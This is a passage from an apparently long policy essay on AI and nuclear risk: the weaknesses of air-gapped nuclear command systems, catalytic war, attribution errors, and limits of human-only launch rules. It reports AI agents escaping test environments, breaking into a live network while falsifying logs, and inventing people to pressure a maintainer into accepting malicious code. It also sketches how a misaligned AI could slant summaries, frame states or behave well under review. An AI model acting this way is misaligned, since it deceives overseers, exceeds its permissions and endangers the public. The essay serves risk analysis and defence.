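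The board concluded that the Pentagon could not be confident of defending its systems against attackers at this level, and that nobody had assessed most American nuclear systems from end to end against such an attack. A 2007 Air Force study had covered part of the problem, but only for land-based missiles. The board wanted Strategic Command to take responsibility for keeping nuclear command and the weapons usable under attack. The situation may have improved in the 13 years since then, but any later assessments are probably classified.

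The board believed that nuclear deterrence would survive "only because" the most capable attackers were a few states with a great deal to lose, and because the United States could probably work out who was behind a very large attack. That argument is less reassuring now, because a misaligned AI may have no cities or population to lose, and investigators might well blame one of those states for an attack by the AI.

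GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) covers American weapons in general. Congress's auditors reviewed security tests from 2012 to 2017 and interviewed officials from nine large weapons programmes. Testers routinely found weaknesses that could threaten a weapon's mission. They took control of systems with fairly simple tools and went largely unnoticed. GAO noted that outsiders might still reach an air-gapped system by other means. Some weapons have no network connection of their own but depend on a system that has one, such as an electrical system.

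Secrecy kept GAO from naming any nuclear weapon, and the nine programmes were not a representative sample. The weapons were still in development, so their makers may have fixed the faults before the weapons entered service. The officials' attitude is probably more relevant to air gaps than any single fault, because people who believe that a gap protects them have less reason to inspect what comes through it. Programme managers told GAO that their systems were secure and dismissed some test results as unrealistic.

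### How modernisation changes isolation

Nuclear command systems are isolated partly because they are old. Hays explains that many of their components were originally analogue and that the United States is only now replacing them with digital systems. He expects the new equipment to be faster and more resilient, but also vulnerable to cyberattack and electronic interference in ways the old equipment was not. Planners will also have to secure a supply chain for modern chips and software, a problem that was different or absent before.

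The new systems will also have to work with Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's plan to link the sensors and forces of all the armed services. Each of these links has good reasons behind it. For example, a commander with access to more sensors is less likely to believe a false alarm from one of them. But every link is another place where bad data or software could enter, and a network with hundreds of links is hard for any one person to understand.

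Another Defense Science Board task force advised that new nuclear weapons systems should not be "networked by default", according to Federal News Network. This is sensible advice because designers would have to justify each connection, instead of security staff having to argue for removing it later.

The board's 2013 proposal for conventional forces shows what serious separation would involve. It would set aside a small force, for example 20 aircraft out of a fleet of hundreds, and keep it completely separate. The board accepted that these aircraft would be slightly less capable in normal conditions without the wider network. It also ruled out dual-role aircraft such as the B-52 bomber, which can carry nuclear or conventional weapons. Such entanglement, in which nuclear and conventional forces share satellites, networks or bases, makes a true air gap almost impossible. A dual-role bomber,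 for example, has to exchange data with the conventional forces it works with.

Keeping the old equipment forever is unsafe too, because spare parts become scarce and few people still understand the software. Peter Haigh, a senior official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, advised organisations in December 2026 to take old systems offline if they cannot effectively scan, update or monitor them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. This advice supports air gaps, but a system that carries warnings or launch orders cannot do its job offline. Replacing such a system with equipment that records its own activity and checks every message could well improve safety, provided designers do not connect the new equipment to everything else.

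### What AI can do on a connected network

AI systems have become much better at breaking into networks since the spring of 2026. AISI, a British institute, measures this skill on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, takes an attacker 32 steps, from first exploring the network to gaining full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish.

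AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model. It failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model completed both ranges a month later.

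These networks were small and had nobody defending them, so AISI built harder ones. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, December 2026) reports the results for Zero Energy, a network with stronger security and no deliberate way in. The run counts for that test come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Published | Simulated network | Model | Successful runs |
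|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
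| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing for Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, which is probably its fastest run. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network.

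OpenAI's assessment is consistent with this trend. In September 2026, the company treated GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework. The rating covers cyberattacks in general and was not based on any test against a nuclear system.

The Zero Energy result has important limits. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks. Automatic security software protected the network, but no security team was watching it or responding. Haigh warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But AISI thinks the models are probably more capable than the test showed.

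Because of a mistake in setting up the network, the models also started with access to internal systems that its designers had meant to keep out of reach. This makes the result weaker evidence of the models' skill, but it should worry anyone who relies on isolation. Security specialists built the network to be hard to attack, and the National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design, but one part was still less isolated than they intended.

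How the models succeeded also suggests why an air gap would make a difference. According to Help Net Security, they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and combined what they learned from different systems. All of this needs a live connection for hours at a time. An AI separated from its target by a real air gap would have no such connection, so it could not run experiments on the target.

### AI agents that left their tests or reached real people

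According to Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in July 2026 and then broke into Hugging Face's live network. Booz Allen sells cyber defence and has an interest in alarming its readers, but OpenAI also accepts that its agents carried out the attack. Such test environments usually rely on software barriers inside connected computers, so an AI that escapes one has got past a weaker safeguard than an air gap.

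In the same month, an incident at AISI involved agents that testers had deliberately given internet access, so there was no escape. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unapproved actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI found no evidence of harm outside the test, and it places the incident alongside others that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported.

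In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI had not told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI had set up some tasks incorrectly, so they seemed impossible without breaking the rules, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

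This failed attempt may matter more for air gaps than the successful break-ins on simulated networks, because an AI that cannot reach an isolated computer can still try to deceive the people who write that computer's software. GAO notes that many American weapons rely on commercial and open-source software and inherit any weaknesses in it. If a harmful change got into software that a weapon's makers used, their own staff could carry it across the gap in a routine update. The project in the AISI incident has no known link to any weapon, and a military supplier might well have caught the change.

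None of these cases shows that an AI can enter a hardened military system. In AISI's simulations, the models started out connected to the network, and no human defenders tried to stop them. In the real cases, the targets were a technology company, a public software project and people reachable over the internet, not closed military networks with armed guards and their own staff. The Jakarta Post reports recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, but does not say that any of them reached a nuclear system. A government would probably keep such a breach secret, so the lack of a public case is only moderately reassuring.

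AI's rapid progress in hacking is a reason not to rely on its lack of skill. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but its successor solved it every time it was able to finish. Physical separation should remain useful for longer, because hacking skill does not let an AI reach a computer that has no connection. That skill may still give the AI more ways to corrupt what people later carry in.

### Dangers that an air gap does not keep out

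An air gap helps most against an AI that tries to forge a launch order, which was already the hardest thing for an intruder to do. It helps less against an intruder who only wants to cause alarm, because interfering with a shared satellite or a base's power supply would not require entering an isolated network.

False warnings can arrive through approved channels. NORAD's Pathfinder program, for example, merges data from military and commercial sources. An AI that corrupted a commercial source would be sending false data into NORAD without crossing the air gap. To corrupt the merging software itself, the AI would need to cross the gap or be part of the software from the beginning.

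A government that uses an AI decision-support tool would install it inside the air gap itself, and the gap could then make a misaligned tool harder to catch. AISI discovered its July incident about three days after the behaviour began, when its security staff noticed unusual data leaving the test computers. A tool that slanted its summaries on an isolated network would send no data out, so this kind of monitoring would miss it. Its developer might also be unable to see what it was doing or correct it quickly. The government would need its own specialists, with access to the isolated network, to check the tool's work.

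An AI does not need access to a military computer to deceive leaders. The hoax caller who alarmed Pakistan in 2008 used a telephone, and President Trump saw the burning aircraft carrier in a video. An AI could also set two nuclear powers against each other entirely through civilian networks, the news and conventional forces, even if every nuclear computer on both sides stayed isolated and worked as designed.

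## Provoking war between nuclear-armed states

Strategists use the term "catalytic war" for a war between two nuclear powers that a third party sets off. Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, discussed it in his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War* as one of the ways a nuclear war could begin.

During the Cold War, people who worried that a third party might provoke a war between the superpowers usually had another country in mind. That country might fire a missile from a submarine at an American city and hope that the United States would blame the Soviet Union. It might want the superpowers to destroy each other, or it might be losing a war and need a powerful ally to join in. In 1970 Soviet negotiators proposed that the two superpowers act together against any country that tried to provoke a war between them. The United States declined because the proposal was obviously aimed at China. But in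 a 1971 agreement, both governments promised to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion, and of signs of interference with their warning systems.

No country is known to have tried to provoke a war between nuclear-armed states. A country that tried would have needed a missile and a way to hide its origin, and would have risked destruction if the superpowers found out. An AI could use a cyberattack or a false report instead, and it has no territory to bomb. But a cyberattack is much less alarming than a nuclear explosion, so more would have to go wrong before it led to nuclear war.

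### From an incident to a war

| Step | What has to happen | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | Something causes serious damage or alarm | Good security, or signs that it was an accident |
| Attribution | The target blames a nuclear rival | Independent evidence, a credible denial, time to investigate |
| Response | The target retaliates before it learns the truth | A response that leaders can delay or reverse |
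| Escalation | The accused state hits back, and the fighting threatens something vital | Contact between leaders, limits on what each side attacks |

In a catalytic war, the accused state knows that it did nothing, so the retaliation looks to it like unprovoked aggression. It may conclude that its rival invented the incident as an excuse for war. Its denials will then be angry, and the rival may mistake them for bluster.

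An incident could be much more likely to lead to nuclear war in a severe crisis than in a quiet period. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that in a quiet period there is a 20% chance that the target blames the wrong nuclear power, a 20% chance that it then responds with force, a 10% chance that this leads to war, and a 10% chance that the war becomes nuclear. The chance that one incident leads to nuclear war is then 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.04%. In a severe crisis, the four chances might be 50%, 50%, 30% and 20%, which gives 1.5%, almost 40 times as high.

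An AI could also try repeatedly. With 100 independent attempts in quiet periods, the chance that at least one leads to nuclear war would be about 4%. But the attempts would probably not be independent, because a government that had exposed a few false provocations would investigate the next one more carefully.

### How attribution fails

In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq over its obstruction of weapons inspectors, intruders broke into unclassified computers across the American armed forces. Some of these computers supported the logistics the Pentagon would need to move forces to the Gulf. Investigators traced part of the traffic to an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, and officials suspected Iraq. About three weeks later, FBI agents searched the homes of two teenagers in California. Israeli police arrested their mentor, a young man named Ehud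 Tenenbaum, in March.

The technical evidence was accurate, since the traffic had passed through the Gulf, but officials wrongly inferred a motive from its timing and route. An AI that wanted to frame a state could choose when to send such traffic and how to route it.

Other first impressions have also been wrong:

| Incident | First suspicion | Later finding | Time until correction |
|---|---|---|---|
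| Gulf of Tonkin, August 1964 | North Vietnamese boats attacked American ships for a second time | The second attack did not happen | Doubts within hours, official confirmation decades later |
| Intrusions into US military computers, February 1998 | Iraq | Two Californian teenagers and an Israeli | About three weeks |
| Attack on the French broadcaster TV5Monde, April 2015 | Islamic State | Probably a Russian state group | About two months |
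| Attack on the Winter Olympics, February 2018 | North Korea | Russian military intelligence | Several weeks |
| Missile explosion in Poland, November 2022 | Russia | Probably a Ukrainian air defence missile | About a day |

To frame someone else, the hackers in France in 2015 posed as Islamic State supporters, and those at the 2018 Olympics planted code that resembled North Korean work. Researchers exposed the Olympic forgery because one detail of the planted code didn't match the rest of the program, a mistake that a more careful forger might have avoided.

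The Gulf of Tonkin case is the most troubling, because doubts about the reported attack surfaced before the United States retaliated. The American commander at the scene reported within hours that many of the reported torpedoes were doubtful and recommended a full review. President Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes on North Vietnam anyway, and Congress authorised the use of force within three days. Leaders who already expect an attack may act on the first report even if a more accurate one is on its way.

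The other four corrections came before anyone retaliated. Governments rarely have to respond to a cyberattack within minutes, so they usually have time to investigate. The most concerning provocations are therefore those that make leaders believe they cannot wait.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warn that AI-assisted attacks may be difficult to trace, which could tempt attackers and raise the risk of escalation between great powers. A skilled AI might not need to hide its involvement, because investigators would probably suspect one of the few states capable of such an attack.

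Investigators could identify the right computers and still misjudge who controlled them. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the attack to 11–13 July, but the company found only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, but as an American ally it had little reason to suspect a hostile act by Washington. If an American company's agents got into a Chinese military network during a crisis over Taiwan, Chinese investigators could correctly trace the intrusion to the United States, and China's leaders would probably assume that the US government had ordered it. The US government might not know enough to correct them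 for a week or more.

### Entanglement and the road to nuclear use

Even if a false provocation led to fighting, it would start with conventional weapons. In his 2018 article "Escalation through Entanglement", James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment explained how the fighting might then turn nuclear by mistake. When nuclear and conventional forces share satellites or networks, an attack meant to win a conventional battle can also damage a country's nuclear command system.

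Acton's main example is early-warning satellites. American ones watch for nuclear missiles but also detect conventional missiles and help regional defences intercept them. In a war over Taiwan, China would have a good military reason to disable these satellites, so that more of its conventional missiles got through. Officials in Washington would see that they were losing their ability to detect a nuclear attack and might conclude that China was about to launch one, an error Acton calls "misinterpreted warning".

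Acton also describes a "damage-limitation window". A country may plan to reduce the harm from a nuclear attack by destroying some of the enemy's missiles before they are launched and intercepting others in flight. If its sensors and communications begin to fail, its leaders may fear that they will soon be unable to do either, and so feel pressure to act while they can, even if their own nuclear weapons are safe. The "use it or lose it" fear, by contrast, is about losing the weapons themselves.

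An AI could provoke either reaction by tampering with a shared satellite system while two countries were already fighting. The US government said in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review that it might consider using nuclear weapons in response to a non-nuclear attack on its nuclear command or warning systems. This threat was meant to deter such attacks, but it gives an AI no reason to hold back if another state will be blamed.

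The closest real test is more reassuring. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones reportedly struck two Russian early-warning radars, at Armavir and near Orsk. American officials told reporters they were concerned that Russia might think it was becoming less able to detect an American nuclear attack. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, but it knew who had attacked, and Ukraine has no nuclear weapons to follow up with. Acton's scenario would be much more dangerous if the radars failed during a direct war with the United States and nobody knew why.

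### Wars that states might start over a rival's AI

States could also go to war over AI without being deceived, because they fear what a rival could do with it. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war among the risks. If governments believe that the first country to build human-level AI will be able to dominate the others, they have a reason to use force to stop a rival from building it first. The reason is stronger if the leading country cannot credibly promise to restrain itself.

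The political scientist James Fearon explained in his 1995 article "Rationalist Explanations for War" why such promises matter. War destroys lives and property, so there should usually be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. Rational governments may still fight if each hides information about its strength, if they disagree over something they cannot divide, or if one of them cannot be trusted to keep the settlement later.

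Suppose a country would keep 30% of what it values if it fought now, but expects to keep only 5% if it waits until its rival has a much more powerful AI. It should accept any reliable promise that it will keep more than 30%. But nothing would force the rival to honour the promise once it was dominant, so the weaker country might fight now. Rapid AI progress makes this problem worse by shifting power quickly. It also gives governments more secrets to keep and leaders less time to understand what has changed.

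Nuclear weapons greatly weaken this argument. If fighting now would mean a nuclear war that left the weaker country with almost nothing, waiting would be better even at 5%. A government would choose war only if it thought that domination by its rival was as bad as destruction, or that it could attack without starting a nuclear war.

AI safety researcher Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Schmidt and Scale AI founder Wang think states do have such an option. They expect governments to sabotage any rival AI project that seems likely to give one country control over the rest. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and think it could be a stable form of deterrence. They describe an escalation from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, then physical strikes, and finally wider hostilities.

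They argue that a large AI project is hard to protect. Data centres above ground cannot withstand hypersonic missiles. Building them deep underground would take three to five times as long and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders or hackers could still interfere. They conclude that a government considering racing ahead should expect a rival to stop it, and might decide not to try.

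Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary. They acknowledge that the arrangement needs careful upkeep, because "rumors alone can spark fears" that a rival is about to take an unacceptable risk. They want each side to make clear how its responses would escalate, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections.

The historical evidence for their argument is mixed. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and decided against it. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but neither country had nuclear weapons. An attack on an AI project in China or the United States would be an attack on a nuclear power, and no government has tried anything comparable.

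MAIM also depends on signals much less clear than a nuclear explosion. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the results of training an AI model are hard to predict even when nothing has gone wrong, which would help a saboteur stay hidden. This unpredictability could also make an ordinary failure look like sabotage. Governments would have to decide whether to retaliate without knowing whether an attack had happened or being able to measure the project's military value.

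### How an AI could exploit these fears

Governments already fear each other's AI projects, so a misaligned AI could work by confirming what leaders suspect, which takes less evidence than changing their minds.

An intelligence agency might rely on a slanted AI tool to estimate how close a rival is to a breakthrough. If the estimate alarmed officials into sabotaging the rival's project, the rival would see a real attack and respond to it. An AI that helps run a laboratory could do similar harm by letting engineers believe that foreign hackers caused a failed training run.

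A misaligned AI could also exploit some of the remedies. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI could inspect a rival's data centre and report only whether it complies with an agreement, so that no secrets leak. This might make inspections acceptable to governments that would never admit foreign officials. But this secrecy would also make the verdict hard for people to check, and a misaligned inspector could report a violation that did not exist or hide a real one.

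A far-sighted AI would have a strong reason not to provoke a war, because data centres would be among the first targets in a conflict over AI. But an AI with no plan to provoke one, like the agents that broke into Hugging Face, could still cause suspicion between states by accident.

### Why most provocations do not lead to war

Nuclear powers have tolerated far worse provocations than a suspicious computer fault. On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet missile crew shot down an American U-2 aircraft over Cuba, killing its pilot. President John F. Kennedy chose not to retaliate. He rightly doubted that Moscow had escalated deliberately, since officers in Cuba had fired without Khrushchev's approval.

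In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile that landed in Pakistan, and took two days to admit it. Pakistan protested but did not fire back. The missile was unarmed and killed nobody, which made restraint much easier. Russia's NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 caused an estimated $10 billion of damage worldwide, including to companies in the United States and other NATO countries. Western governments took about eight months to formally blame Russia, and the United States responded mainly with sanctions.

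Leaders have also avoided using nuclear weapons after wars began. The United States did not use them in Korea or Vietnam, nor did the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. India and Pakistan fought in 1999, soon after both had tested nuclear weapons, and neither used them. Russia has made nuclear threats throughout its war in Ukraine without carrying them out. So a provocation that starts a conventional conflict is still far from causing nuclear use.

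Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) agree in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that no smaller conflict of the Cold War grew into a war between the great powers, but they dispute that the risk was low. They credit crisis management, which sometimes only barely succeeded. The superpowers could talk to each other, had hours to make decisions, recognised each other's nuclear red lines and could keep some distance from the smaller states they supported. Kempkey and colleagues think AI could erode these protections by leaving less time for decisions and filling the news with falsehoods, though it might also improve crisis management.

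Their model of direct escalation multiplies four quantities:

chance of great-power war = rate of smaller conflicts × rate of great-power involvement × rate of escalation × (1 − rate of de-escalation)

They give no numbers for the last term, but it shows why the historical record may be misleading. If leaders defuse 99% of escalating conflicts, 1% lead to war. If AI reduced their success rate to 90%, 10% would lead to war, making the risk ten times as high.

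The record also cannot rule out a modest risk of nuclear war in each crisis. If each of 30 serious crises had carried a 10% risk, the chance of avoiding nuclear war in all of them would have been only about 4% (0.9^30). At 2% per crisis, it would have been about 55%. The absence of nuclear war is therefore good evidence that most provocations fail, but the risk per crisis could still be unacceptable if an AI could cause crises repeatedly.

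An isolated provocation by an AI would probably fail. The danger is greatest when the two states are already in a crisis, the incident affects something connected to nuclear forces, and leaders believe they must respond before investigators can finish. Smaller conflicts may give an AI the opportunity for such a provocation. Kempkey and colleagues cite a count of 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since records began in 1946, and note that different great powers now support India and Pakistan.

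### The US-China incident channel

A direct line between governments could help with attribution, because a government could use it to explain that an AI had acted without its approval. On 20 September 2026, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI alert system to Chinese officials in New York, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Five days later, after a summit between President Trump and President Xi Jinping, the White House announced that the two countries would set up a communication channel for incidents and hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits.

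The two governments published nearly identical terms. The main difference was that Washington wrote of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while Beijing kept the usual term (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Both governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). That work may matter more for nuclear risk, since a false provocation could look like an ordinary military incident with no sign of AI in it.

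Much about the channel is undecided. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one alerts the other. He thought an agent gaining unauthorised access to the other country's systems was a likely trigger for an alert. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said news of any incident affecting nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly. As of 17 November, neither government had explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

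Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the meeting brought a promise of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. Three days earlier, the United States had restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). By late November there was no public sign that the channel was in use.

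Bessent said after the meeting that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is his description, not a published text. Such an agreement would do little to prevent a catalytic war, because people would make every decision to retaliate.

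Even a working channel would have limits. A government can send a warning only after it learns what its companies' systems have done, and OpenAI needed about a week to connect its agents to the Hugging Face attack. The government must also be willing to admit an embarrassing failure to its main rival. The rival then has to believe the explanation, even though a government that had ordered the attack could also blame a runaway AI. Logs and other technical evidence would make the explanation more convincing, unless the AI had falsified them.

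A call during a crisis also helps only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis begins. Routine exchanges about minor incidents could build that habit. They would also show each side what genuine AI accidents look like, which would help its investigators judge the next claim that an incident was an accident.

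## What a rule that only humans may launch protects against

The agreement Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting resembles an earlier promise by several nuclear powers that only people may decide to use nuclear weapons. This human-only launch rule keeps a government from giving launch authority to a machine, but it does much less to stop an AI from misleading the person who has that authority.

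### What governments have promised

In Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025, *Sense of Congress with respect to use of artificial intelligence*, the U.S. Congress welcomes AI as a way to strengthen early warning and communications, but asks for particular care. It also states the policy that Hays quotes, that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The safeguards it names, such as the validation of orders, mostly apply after the president has decided, and the section does not limit how AI may inform the decision.

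On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". France and Britain promise human control over more of the process, including the information that leaders receive. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (resolution 80/23, 2025) quotes both statements and adds a further demand.

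| Commitment | What people must control | Legal force | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1638, United States | The validation of orders and the carrying out of the president's decision | A law, but only a statement of policy, with no penalty | What the president hears before deciding |
| Biden and Xi | The decision to use nuclear weapons | A political statement | Warning, advice and the carrying out of orders |
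| France and Britain | "All actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | A political statement | How much a person must do to count as involved |
| Resolution 80/23 | All nuclear command, control and communications systems | A recommendation | What counts as control and oversight |

The French and British wording is the most useful against a misaligned AI because it covers information as well as orders. The Biden administration set a similar rule for American agencies in October 2024. According to the Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*, agencies could not use AI to remove a person from actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons, and no agency could get a waiver. But a later president can withdraw such a rule without asking Congress. Even the broad wording is easy to satisfy,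 because an analyst who passes on an AI's summary without reading the reports behind it still counts as involved.

Congress is considering a firmer rule. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the next defence act that would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee left out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. Under the draft, AI could therefore still help write the options a president chooses from.

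The draft would also make the Pentagon record AI failures and near misses. The House of Representatives included a similar reporting programme in the version it passed in July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Such records might help officers notice a tool that keeps making errors in the same direction. In mid-November Congress had not agreed on a final text, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

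The UN resolution passed on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine opponents, and six of them have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The other three were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic.

The United States, Britain and France had promised human control themselves, but they voted against the resolution, which demands it over the whole of nuclear command and begins by calling disarmament the only absolute guarantee against nuclear use. Nuclear powers often oppose texts of that kind, so the vote is not evidence that these governments want machines to launch. The resolution also urges nuclear states to publish how they put human control into practice. That request could be more useful than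 the demand for control, because outsiders could examine a published procedure.

Russia had made no matching promise by then. The General Assembly noted only the American, Chinese, French and British statements, and urged other governments to make similar ones. Under Russia's published nuclear doctrine, the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons, which implies human control but is not a commitment about AI. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy head of Russia's Security Council, publicly reminded Donald Trump of Dead Hand, the Soviet retaliation system, during an exchange of threats.

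Other governments have almost no way to check these promises. They can read a law and photograph a missile silo from space, but they cannot see whether the launch software requires a human decision. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) think in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that a ban on automated launch would be extremely hard, perhaps impossible, to verify, because no state is likely to share its source code. They still want a legally binding treaty that each member would also write into its own law, since breaking a public promise is politically damaging. They describe the current agreement between Washington and Beijing as informal.

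### What the rule stops and what it allows

The human-only launch rule protects against false warnings. A machine with launch authority would fire as soon as it accepted a warning, while a person might doubt it, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983. If a person rejected 19 out of 20 false warnings, the rule would prevent 95% of the mistaken launches that the machine would have made.

That benefit depends on the person having evidence that the deceiver does not control. Suppose an AI also corrupts that evidence in half the cases, and in those cases the person rejects only one false warning in five. About 43% of false warnings would then succeed (0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 80%), even though the government followed the rule every time. A president who orders a strike because of a forged recording or a slanted summary also follows the rule. The rule does not stop an intruder from forging an order either; the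 codes and the two-person rule are meant to prevent that.

Isabelle Williams, a senior director at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, made a similar argument in NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026). She thinks it is unclear what meaningful human control would be if leaders relied on AI-produced assessments, or if AI had sped up events so much that people needed it to keep up. In 2025, Shaw and colleagues reported the same worry, that a "human in the loop" may be necessary but not sufficient.

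The head of Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, gave this argument some support in March 2026. He said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it analyse and interpret vast streams of data, according to the Arms Control Association. His statement is consistent with Section 1638 and the Biden-Xi statement, because he was not describing a machine that decides on a launch. It is much harder to tell whether this use of AI meets the French and British standard, which depends on how closely his officers check the software's output.

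Supporters of the rule can fairly reply that nobody designed it to ensure that leaders are well informed, and that dropping it would make every other weakness worse. Governments also give up very little by keeping it. But they may treat the rule as sufficient and stop asking where a commander's information comes from.

### Fail-safe reviews

Williams wants each nuclear state to answer that question with a fail-safe review, a comprehensive and independent examination of how its nuclear systems could lead to accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Each government would repeat the review periodically. It would choose its own reviewers, so no foreigner would need to see its secrets, but the reviewers should not be the people who built or run the systems.

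Berghofer (2025), writing for the European Leadership Network, says the network has promoted such reviews since March 2020 with NTI and two other networks. The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe* lists a 2026 joint statement of support that also includes the Grandview Institution, a research group in Beijing. This suggests that at least some Chinese experts are open to the idea, though it does not commit their government.

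The United States held a review of this kind in the early 1990s, led by Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the UN, and Congress ordered another in the defence act for fiscal 2022. A gap of 30 years between reviews may be tolerable for missile silos, but AI systems would need more frequent reviews because companies replace their models every few months.

A good review can find faults that nobody inside the system suspected, like the exposed naval transmitter in Maine that Blair described. To do the same for AI, reviewers would have to trace every route by which a model's output reaches a commander, including ordinary office software. They would also need an unusual combination of expertise. Williams points out that the people who build advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI.

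She also warns that past reviews rested on assumptions that may no longer hold, for example that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. A misaligned AI could break both assumptions by behaving well while reviewers are watching. Reviewers would learn more by assuming that the tool's output was false and checking whether its users would find out. In an exercise, they might give officers a summary with the reassuring reports removed and time how long it took anyone to notice.

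An essay in War on the Rocks proposes a numerical standard borrowed from the regulation of civil nuclear power. Governments would agree on a maximum acceptable probability of an accidental launch, and each would have to keep its own risk below that. This would make it harder to claim that a system is safe just because a person is involved. But nobody could confirm a very low probability from experience, so engineers would have to estimate it from models of how parts and people fail. Those models are least reliable for an AI that deceives people and chooses when to act.

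### Whether more people should have to agree

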